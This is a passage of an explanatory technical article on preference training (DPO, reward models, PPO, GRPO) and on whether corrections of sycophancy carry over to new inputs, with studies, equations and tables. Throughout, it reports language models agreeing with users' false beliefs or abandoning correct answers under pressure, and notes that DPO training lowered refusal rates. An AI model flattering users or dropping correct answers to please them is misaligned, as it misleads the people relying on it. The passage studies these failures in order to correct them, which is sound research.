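# Contrastive feedback for language models and how far its corrections carry over to new inputs

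## What contrastive feedback is and what counts as a new input

Contrastive feedback corrects a language model by training it on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, one showing the failure and one showing the desired behaviour. Developers apply it after the model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of how to follow instructions. They use it to make answers more helpful as well as to remove particular faults. Users will still type inputs that resemble none of the training pairs, however many pairs developers collect. Whether the correction holds on those inputs depends on how they differ from the pairs, and they can differ in several ways.

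Suppose a user says they believe the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks whether they are correct, and the model says yes. This is an example of sycophancy, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines as a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or seems to believe, often instead of telling the truth. A model can be sycophantic even when it can give the correct answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) give the example of an assistant that correctly names John Donne as the author of "Song", but discusses the poem as Sylvia Plath's once the user attributes it to her.

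To correct this, a developer can write a preference pair, which is a prompt with a better response, called the chosen response, and a worse one, called the rejected response. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of what happens inside models when they agree with falsehoods, contains a template for this case: "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?" Here q is a trivia question and w is a wrong answer. The upper row of the table shows the pair with the Australian example filled in. The lower row shows the reverse case, in which the user is right.

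| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney. Am I correct? | No. The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Yes, you are correct. |
| I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra. Am I correct? | Yes, you are correct. | No. The capital of Australia is Sydney. |

The mirror pair is included because a model trained only on examples like the upper row could do well by disagreeing with everyone.

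### Training on the pair

The simplest way to use the table is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which ignores the rejected responses in the right-hand column and raises the probability of the example responses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes SFT and alternative methods with one formula, in which each update is the gradient of a response's log-probability times a coefficient. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so every example gets the same positive weight and no update directly lowers the probability of "Yes, you are correct". Because probabilities must sum to one, raising some responses lowers others, but the decrease can fall on any of the other responses the model might have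 written.

Another route uses both columns to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response to a prompt with a single number. The usual way to turn two scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences in the data probable under this formula. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, because the reward model is reliable only for responses fairly close to those in its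 own training data.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples outputs from the current model and compares their rewards with the expected reward, as estimated by a learned critic. PPO raises the probability of outputs that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It clips the objective so that changing a probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, in one round of updates brings no further benefit.

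*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper. Each response's reward, minus the group's mean and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how much training raises or lowers that response's probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model thus comes to resemble the better answers in the group.

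PPO and GRPO are online training methods, meaning the model learns from responses it has just produced. If the model starts giving in to the user in another way, such as by saying "Many people would say so!", that response appears in the sample, and the reward model can score it low if it detects the evasion. Offline training uses a set of responses fixed in advance, so evasions outside that set never appear.

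### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is offline in its standard form, and it does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same goal as before, high reward with little drift, and used the fact that its best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

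In words, the ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the probabilities of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, while $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for the chosen and the rejected response, and it vanishes when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from four log-probabilities:

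$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model from the start of DPO. The function $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as above, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, with larger values keeping the model closer to the reference during training.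 The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the implicit reward of a response. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

One gradient step on a pair changes the parameters to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely. The two parts of the step have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. It falls to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4, but it is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The weight measures how badly the implicit rewards still misorder the pair, so the step shrinks as the margin grows, and training acts mostly on pairs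 that the model has not yet got right.

These margins are larger than they look. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a margin of 2 means that the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has grown almost 500-million-fold since training began. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so across a hundred tokens this change comes to a factor of about 1.2 per token. The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow without the chosen response itself becoming more likely.

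The subtraction also affects generalisation. Where two responses open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the pair until the responses diverge. From there it learns from every difference between them, including those the developer never considered. In the upper row of the table, the chosen response is true, but it also begins with "No" and is longer than the other response. Training on that row alone fits "correct the user's mistake" and "write more" equally well. Distinguishing the two requires the mirror pair, where the chosen response is short and begins with "Yes".

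*KTO* (2024) learns from single responses, each labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. *ORPO* (2024) adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses under the current model, so it needs no reference model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) classes both with DPO as contrastive because their data carry a negative signal as well as a positive one.

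DPO is no longer the method leading laboratories talk about most. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert lists several recent open models trained with DPO or a closely related method, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. But he suspects that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can reach better performance. One limit of DPO he names is the coverage of its fixed dataset.

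### Kinds of new input

The mildest test changes only the question. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* takes its training pairs from one part of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and holds back fifty other questions, which it puts into the same template with the same two kinds of response. This shows whether the model has memorised its training set or learned something more general, though that may be as narrow as how to handle sentences ending in "Am I correct?"

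In a new domain, the subject or the task changes but the failure is recognisably the same. For example, a user might show the model a poem and say how much they like it, hoping for praise. Sharma and colleagues test for this by adding a similar sentence to requests for feedback on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. A poem has no single correct assessment, so flattery is harder to identify than a false statement about Australia's capital. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) divides its test prompts for sycophancy into five domains: facts, morals, the user's beliefs about themselves, the user's own work, and the nature of AI. How different two domains have to be is largely a matter of convention. *DeepSeekMath* counts two mathematics benchmarks as in-domain for its reinforcement learning and all its other benchmarks as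 out-of-domain, even though those also test mathematics. A claim that a correction "generalises out of domain" therefore means little unless the reader knows how much the domains differ.

Translating an input into a new language can change nearly every token while keeping the meaning the same. The claim about Sydney has the same right answer in Korean as in English, but the Korean sentence shares almost no text with the training pair. If the correction still carries over, training must have changed something the model uses in both languages. Transfer across languages also matters in practice because few developers can afford to write preference pairs in every language their users speak.

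Another kind of new input breaks a correlation that held in training. Suppose every false claim in the training prompts started with "I believe" and every true one with "I know". The phrase would be a spurious feature, because it would accompany the better response in training without making it better. A false claim starting with "I know" would reveal whether a model had learned to rely on the phrase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a more realistic case. If users in a preference dataset are mostly right, the chosen responses will tend to agree with them, as they should. But the model may learn a broader link between agreement and reward, which would lead it to agree even when a user is wrong. Such inputs are easy to overlook because they look familiar. Held-out examples from the same source contain the same correlation, so they cannot reveal the problem, however many there are.

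Sometimes the correction should not apply at all. A model that contradicts a user who correctly says Canberra is Australia's capital has overgeneralised, meaning it has applied the correction where it wasn't intended. Other claims are harder to handle. The labels that Bhattacharjee and colleagues attach to users' claims include "contested", where serious evidence exists on both sides, "religious or value-based", and "unverifiable", for personal experiences that no outsider can establish. Someone who writes that a year of grief has been the hardest of their life is not asking for a fact-check. A model that has simply learned to say no both overgeneralises and relies on a spurious feature, but the two problems need different remedies. A developer breaks a spurious correlation by adding pairs in which one feature appears without the other, and limits a correction by adding examples where it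 should not apply.

Long or open-ended conversations are the hardest to imitate in a training set. The pairs in the table are single exchanges, whereas Blank and colleagues test whether a model that answers a factual multiple-choice question correctly keeps its answer after the user objects. They word the objection in eleven ways of differing force, because a model may keep its answer after one and change it after another. Further into a conversation, the model's own earlier replies become part of its input, so if one reply makes a small concession, the next has to build on it or take it back. The context may also hold a profile of the user or a record of past chats, both of which Bhattacharjee and colleagues place before their test questions. An open-ended exchange, such as one about a business plan, may have no answer key to check the model against.

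### Pair accuracy, behaviour rate and win rate

Studies of these inputs report results in different units, and a good figure in one does not guarantee a good figure in another.

Pair accuracy is the share of unseen preference pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. A reward model supplies that score directly. For a model trained with DPO, the implicit reward can serve as the score, and a pair counts as correct when its margin (the better response's reward minus the worse one's) is above zero. The measure takes little compute because the model does not have to generate anything, so it does not test the responses users would see. An implicit reward also measures only change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model made the sycophantic reply a hundred times as likely as the honest one, and training reduced that to ten times. The margin is positive, so the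 pair counts as correct even though the sycophantic reply is still ten times as likely.

A behaviour rate is the share of the model's own responses that show the behaviour being corrected. Blank and colleagues measure the percentage of cases in which the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, over 1,000 questions and averaged across the eleven objections. They picked questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first, so a switch cannot be explained by the model not knowing the answer. The average can still hide differences between objections, as when a model keeps its answer after a mild objection but abandons it after a forceful one.

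Free-form replies need a careful definition of the behaviour and a grader, often another language model, whose mistakes affect the measured rate. A plain agreement rate would wrongly count the "yes" to Canberra as a failure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore have their grader assess the user's claim as well as the model's reply. The grader places the reply in one of seven classes, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags agreement only where the claim called for a challenge. But it does not raise that flag when the model strongly challenges a valid claim, so a model that contradicted everyone would show no inappropriate agreement. A behaviour rate therefore needs a second measure, taken on inputs where the correction should not apply.

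Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or machine judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, such as an earlier version's reply. (The reference response is unrelated to the reference model in the DPO loss.) Win rate can pick up faults that a behaviour rate ignores, such as curtness or muddle in a reply that corrects the user. But Sharma and colleagues warn that people, and reward models trained on people's preferences, sometimes favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes research in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality. A judge with this preference will reward the failure that the training was meant to remove. The judge's task also matters, because someone voting for the answer they personally like may be making a different judgement from an annotator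 who has values in mind, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. And if only a few test prompts contain a false claim, the win rate will hardly change whether or not the correction worked.

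## Ranking unseen pairs correctly and answering correctly

A model trained with DPO can serve as its own judge by ranking responses with its implicit reward. In iterative DPO, the model writes several new responses to each prompt, a judge picks the best and the worst, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. If the model judges well enough, no separate reward model is needed. But the implicit reward is often less reliable than a separate reward model when the wording is unfamiliar. High pair accuracy also doesn't establish that a correction has generalised, because even a perfect ranking doesn't determine what the model will write.

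### The implicit reward against a separate reward model

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of each language model, which had 2 or 7 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs, one with DPO and one as a separate reward model. They then compared the two versions' pair accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and in five out-of-distribution settings.

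| Training pairs | Out-of-distribution test pairs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (varied prompts, judged by GPT-4) | Five other preference datasets | Prompts and responses |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations, judged by users) | Five other preference datasets | Prompts and responses |
| HH-RLHF (conversations, judged by people) | Five other preference datasets | Prompts and responses |
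| UltraFeedback | New responses to UltraFeedback prompts, written by two versions of Llama 3 8B | Responses |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of news articles | Prompts |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate, with the separate model doing better in 52 per cent of comparisons. On the other datasets, it did better in more than 90 per cent. Across the five settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the separate model's on average, and 7 points lower at most. These gaps are larger than they seem, because guessing gets half the pairs right and most of the out-of-distribution scores were in the sixties. For example, when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on HH-RLHF, both models scored 70.8 per cent on held-out pairs, but on the other datasets the implicit reward scored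 59.7 per cent and the separate model 64.1.

There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored about a point higher than the separate model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. The largest losses came when both the prompts and the responses differed a lot from the training data.

The implicit reward, the weaker judge, also produced a weaker model. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B and measured its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 5.9 to 10.1 per cent. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with the separate reward model as judge, but only 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward.

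These were small models from 2024, and the study covered only English. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, gives more recent figures. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, while four separate reward models of similar size ranked between 62 and 70 per cent correctly. However, the models had different training data, so the use of an implicit reward may not explain the whole gap.

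### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

The gap is odd because the two reward models are almost the same: they can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to the last step, where the model's internal state becomes a score. A separate reward model takes the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the response, and multiplies it by a learned vector. The implicit reward instead adds up how much more or less likely each token has become since training began.

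To see why this matters, consider one training step on a pair, and ask how it changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. For the separate reward model, with the hidden representations held fixed, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}\rangle$$

where $h$ is a hidden representation and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The words of the response enter only through its representation. "No, it's Canberra" and "That's a mistake, the capital is Canberra" mean much the same and should have similar representations, so a step that raises the score of one should raise the score of the other.

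For the implicit reward, the same calculation gives a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Each term has a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. It is positive when they are identical but can be negative when they differ, especially when either could plausibly have replaced the other. This is because raising the probability of one token, such as "No" as the first word, leaves less for others, such as "That's". Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the score of its own paraphrase. In a simplified case where every response is a single token, Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50 per cent on tokens absent from the training responses.

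They then tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree and four rejected responses that disagree, and used them to train two kinds of judge, a separate reward model and an implicit reward, from each of four small language models. Both judges ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training had therefore made the implicit reward score paraphrases of the rejected responses higher than paraphrases of the chosen ones.

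Real datasets are less uniform. In a larger experiment, they trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on UltraFeedback and then on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives the average pair accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
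| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs with responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row fits the explanation best. The subject is still mathematics, but the solutions are written differently, and the implicit reward's accuracy drops almost to chance. The third row is surprising because the implicit reward scores ten points higher than the separate judge in an unfamiliar domain. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, and Lin and colleagues had found the opposite. Their Gemma-2B judges, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83 per cent (separate) and 72 per cent (implicit) on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which supplied some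 of the mathematics and code pairs in the later study. It is therefore unclear which judge is more accurate on a new subject. The finding about wording is firmer, because the theory predicted it and the controlled experiment isolated it.

Razin and colleagues reject a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because a DPO-trained model has to write good responses as well as recognise them, and in many tasks writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. They proved that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if training multiplies the total probability of correct responses by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a margin of 1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly would still almost never do so.

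Their test case was the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On unseen networks, its implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of pairs correctly, slightly better than the separate reward model's 98.0. The same model never produced a valid route itself, even for the networks in its training set. The experiment shows that a model can rank unseen pairs correctly without being able to answer correctly, and that having to generate answers cannot be what limits the implicit reward.

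### A guarantee about ranking when labels are noisy

Annotators make mistakes, and studies cited in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) estimate that 25 per cent or more of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Im and Li worked out how much label noise DPO and several related losses can tolerate. They measure error by population risk, which is one minus pair accuracy.

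The result needs a tidy world. Every prompt belongs to one of two groups, such as statements to agree with and statements to reject. The chosen response is a single token, say "Yes", for the first group and another, say "No", for the second, and the rejected response is the other token. The hidden representations of each group cluster around a direction of their own, and the two directions are far enough apart. Each label has the same independent probability $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round, and training stops after a limited number of steps. Then, provided that

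$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

the population risk is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pairs, $d$ the number of dimensions in a hidden representation, $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly each group clusters, and $c$ a constant. The $O$ term, which includes another constant, shrinks as the dataset grows, so with enough pairs almost half the labels can be wrong without making the ranking unreliable. The bound also depends heavily on the clustering. At 4,096 dimensions, a figure Im and Li give for Llama models, a $\gamma$ of 0.25 makes the exponential about one in ten billion, but a $\gamma$ of 0.05 makes it 0.37, which leaves the bound nearly useless.

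Im and Li also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about particular dispositions and reversed a growing share of the labels. Accuracy held up with more labels reversed for "willingness to make acausal trades" (roughly, cooperating with parties one cannot influence directly), where the representations were well separated, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer together.

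In this theory, new prompts come from the same two clusters as the training prompts, and the two possible responses never change. The theory is therefore compatible with the proof that the implicit reward does no better than chance on unseen tokens. Its guarantee also covers only the sign of the margin, so a model could satisfy it fully and still rarely give the better answer.

### A rising margin and a less likely answer

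A single pair shows how this can happen. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model starts identical to the reference model. During training, the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −40 to −45, and that of the rejected response falls from −42 to −60.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −40 | −45 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −42 | −60 |
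| Implicit reward of the chosen response | 0 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected response | 0 | 0.1 × (−18) = −1.8 |
| Margin | 0 | −0.5 − (−1.8) = 1.3 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.241 |

Training has gone well by the measures a developer usually watches. The margin has risen from 0 to 1.3, the loss has fallen by almost two thirds, and the pair now counts as correct. But the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before, and the margin grew only because the rejected response became about 66 million times less likely. The margin and loss would have been the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen to −35 and the rejected response's had fallen to −50, but the chosen response would then have been about 150 times more likely than before training.

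*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the DPO loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, even if the chosen response doesn't become more likely. Because the loss uses log probabilities, a small absolute cut in an already small probability can greatly widen the margin between the two responses. In a training run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's probability rises slightly and then declines, while the rejected response's probability falls throughout.

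### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where chosen responses become less likely on average even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

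They produced the catastrophic kind with one prompt and one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they instead trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes", so the harm came with the pair of responses that were close in meaning.

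A toy version of their analysis shows why training a model to favour "No" over "Never" can make it answer "Yes". Give each word a number for how affirmative it is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". A training step shifts the model's internal state by the difference between "No" and "Never", −1 − (−2) = +1. That shift changes each word's score by the word's own number, so "Never" loses 2, "No" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both, and after enough steps it takes nearly all the probability. A real model represents words with thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same. Subtracting one response from a similar one largely cancels what they share, and the remaining difference can shift the model towards a response the developer didn't intend.

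Any one whole response has such a small probability (a log-probability of −40 is about 4 in a billion billion) that lowering it further would make no noticeable difference. The danger is that an update could also lower the probability of all similar responses. Razin and colleagues looked for this in refusal training, where a judge model can sort responses into refusals and non-refusals. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses from each model to every prompt. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals.

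DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4, and the rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only aim of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

Their remedy was to remove pairs whose responses look too much alike to the model. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

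$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

$H_c$ is the sum of the model's hidden representations over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A high score means the two sums are similar. To test the measure, DPO was run on separate sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

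In the refusal experiment, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT term to the loss, so that training also raises the chosen response directly, prevented the drop too, but it improved refusal less than filtering did. Human-labelled pairs with responses from a variety of other models caused no displacement in the first place. Filtering worked when the researchers kept up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more, so a developer would have to discard most of the data.

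It is less certain how often displacement does harm outside refusal training. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is mostly harmless there. It may do more harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen mathematics and reasoning, and observes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. When a correct solution loses probability, there are therefore few other correct responses that could gain it.

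Later tests have found displacement again. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for four epochs and tracked ten chosen responses. Under DPO, all ten lost probability throughout training. Under SquaredPO, the paper's modified loss, not all of them declined steadily. But falling probabilities alone are not enough to determine whether the displacement is benign, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about large ones.

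### A pirate voice that stayed hidden

Conversely, the wanted behaviour can become far more likely and still never appear. A contributor to a 2026 forum discussion gave an informal, non-peer-reviewed report of this. They ran DPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with pairs in which the chosen response was in a pirate voice and the rejected one was normal. The model did not talk like a pirate on held-out prompts. Longer training, a higher learning rate and a variant of DPO did not solve the problem. Lowering $\beta$ worked best, but it produced the voice only some of the time and damaged the model's answers, even on prompts like those it had trained on.

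A second contributor got the same negative result, then added an instruction to the training and test prompts telling the model to play a fictional character. With this instruction, the model used the pirate voice on about 60 per cent of held-out prompts. However, the contributor reported that figure for a 235-billion-parameter model, so the new prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

The contributor's explanation was that DPO brings out a behaviour only if the starting model is already close enough to showing it, and the arithmetic of the margin supports this. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1.3 means that the pirate reply has become $e^{13}$, or about 440,000, times as likely relative to the normal one. If it began a billion times less likely, it is still more than 2,000 times less likely, and users will almost never see it. Asking for a fictional character raises the pirate reply's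 starting probability. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same margin means a change of $e^{130}$, which is more than enough to bring out the pirate reply, but the lower $\beta$ also lets the model move further from the reference model. That would explain the damaged answers.

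## New domains: summaries, advice and harmful requests

A developer who collects preference pairs on one subject usually hopes that the training will help on others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this by training models on a source domain and scoring them on both that domain and a different target domain. They conclude that offline methods such as DPO fail to transfer unless the model also trains on material from the target domain. Their figures support a narrower claim, partly because one of their main measures can make a better model look worse.

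### Three transfers

| Task | Source domain | Target domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reddit posts | News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail | Win rate against a human summary |
| Giving advice | Questions to AskEngineers, a Reddit forum | Questions to AskCulinary, a Reddit forum | Win rate against the better human answer |
| Handling harmful requests | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm | Safety, as assessed by OpenAI's moderation model |

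The first transfer changes the most. News articles are on average more than twice as long as Reddit posts, and their summaries should be formal and dense rather than chatty like Reddit summaries. In the second, people are still asking strangers on a forum for help, and only the subject changes. In the third, the feedback still corrects the model for helping someone do harm, but the kind of harm changes.

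The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, started as base models with no training in following instructions. OLMo's pretraining data is public, so researchers can check whether test material has leaked into it. Karouzos and colleagues compared SFT with three offline methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) and two online ones (PPO and GRPO). In the standard version, which they call source-only, the model goes through SFT on source responses and then preference training on source pairs. Other versions add target responses to the SFT stage or replace the source responses with them. They also ran the offline methods without an SFT stage.

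GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the summaries and advice. It compared the trained model's response with the human one, presented in random order, and chose the better one.

### The generalisation gap

Karouzos and colleagues measure transfer by the generalisation gap, the source score minus the target score. A small gap is supposed to mean that the model performs almost as well in the new domain. These are the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, in per cent, when all its training used Reddit posts.

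| Training | Source (Reddit) | Target (news) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

On news articles, DPO, GRPO and PPO score within two points of each other, and all three score at least 22 points above SFT. DPO transfers worst when measured by the gap between Reddit and news scores, but its gap is large because it scored so well on Reddit posts. The gap is eight times GRPO's and larger than the untrained model's. A developer who needed both kinds of summary would prefer the DPO model to the GRPO model, since it scores 27 points higher on Reddit posts and less than a point lower on news articles.

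PPO has the smallest gap because it left the model slightly worse at summarising Reddit posts than it was before training. DPO's gap would also shrink if its Reddit summaries got worse, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily better.

Each method's gain over the SFT model it started from is more informative. DPO gained 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news, so nearly three quarters of the improvement carried over. GRPO gained 3 points on Reddit posts and 23 on news. This is a good result but an odd one, because training on Reddit pairs helped far more with news than with Reddit posts, which is hard to describe as learning in one domain and applying it in another.

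The OLMo-3-7B results show the opposite error, in which the gap is tiny but training has achieved almost nothing. The base model scored 41.78 on Reddit posts and 39.14 on news. After source-only DPO it scored 40.74 and 41.70, a gap of −0.96. When the SFT stage included news summaries as well as Reddit ones, the same DPO training produced scores of 87.78 and 66.90. The gap grew to almost 21 points, even though the model scored 25 points higher on news, the target task.

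Researchers in other areas of machine learning have run into the same problem. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for data recorded over time, calls the gap potentially misleading because it doesn't show what score was attainable. If the best possible rule gets 75 per cent of target cases right, a model that scores 85 on the source and 75 on the target has a gap of ten points and no room to improve. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023), on image classifiers, notes that a model may close the gap while getting worse in both settings. It also uses an alternative called effective robustness:

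$$\mathrm{ER} = A_{\mathrm{target}} - \beta(A_{\mathrm{source}})$$

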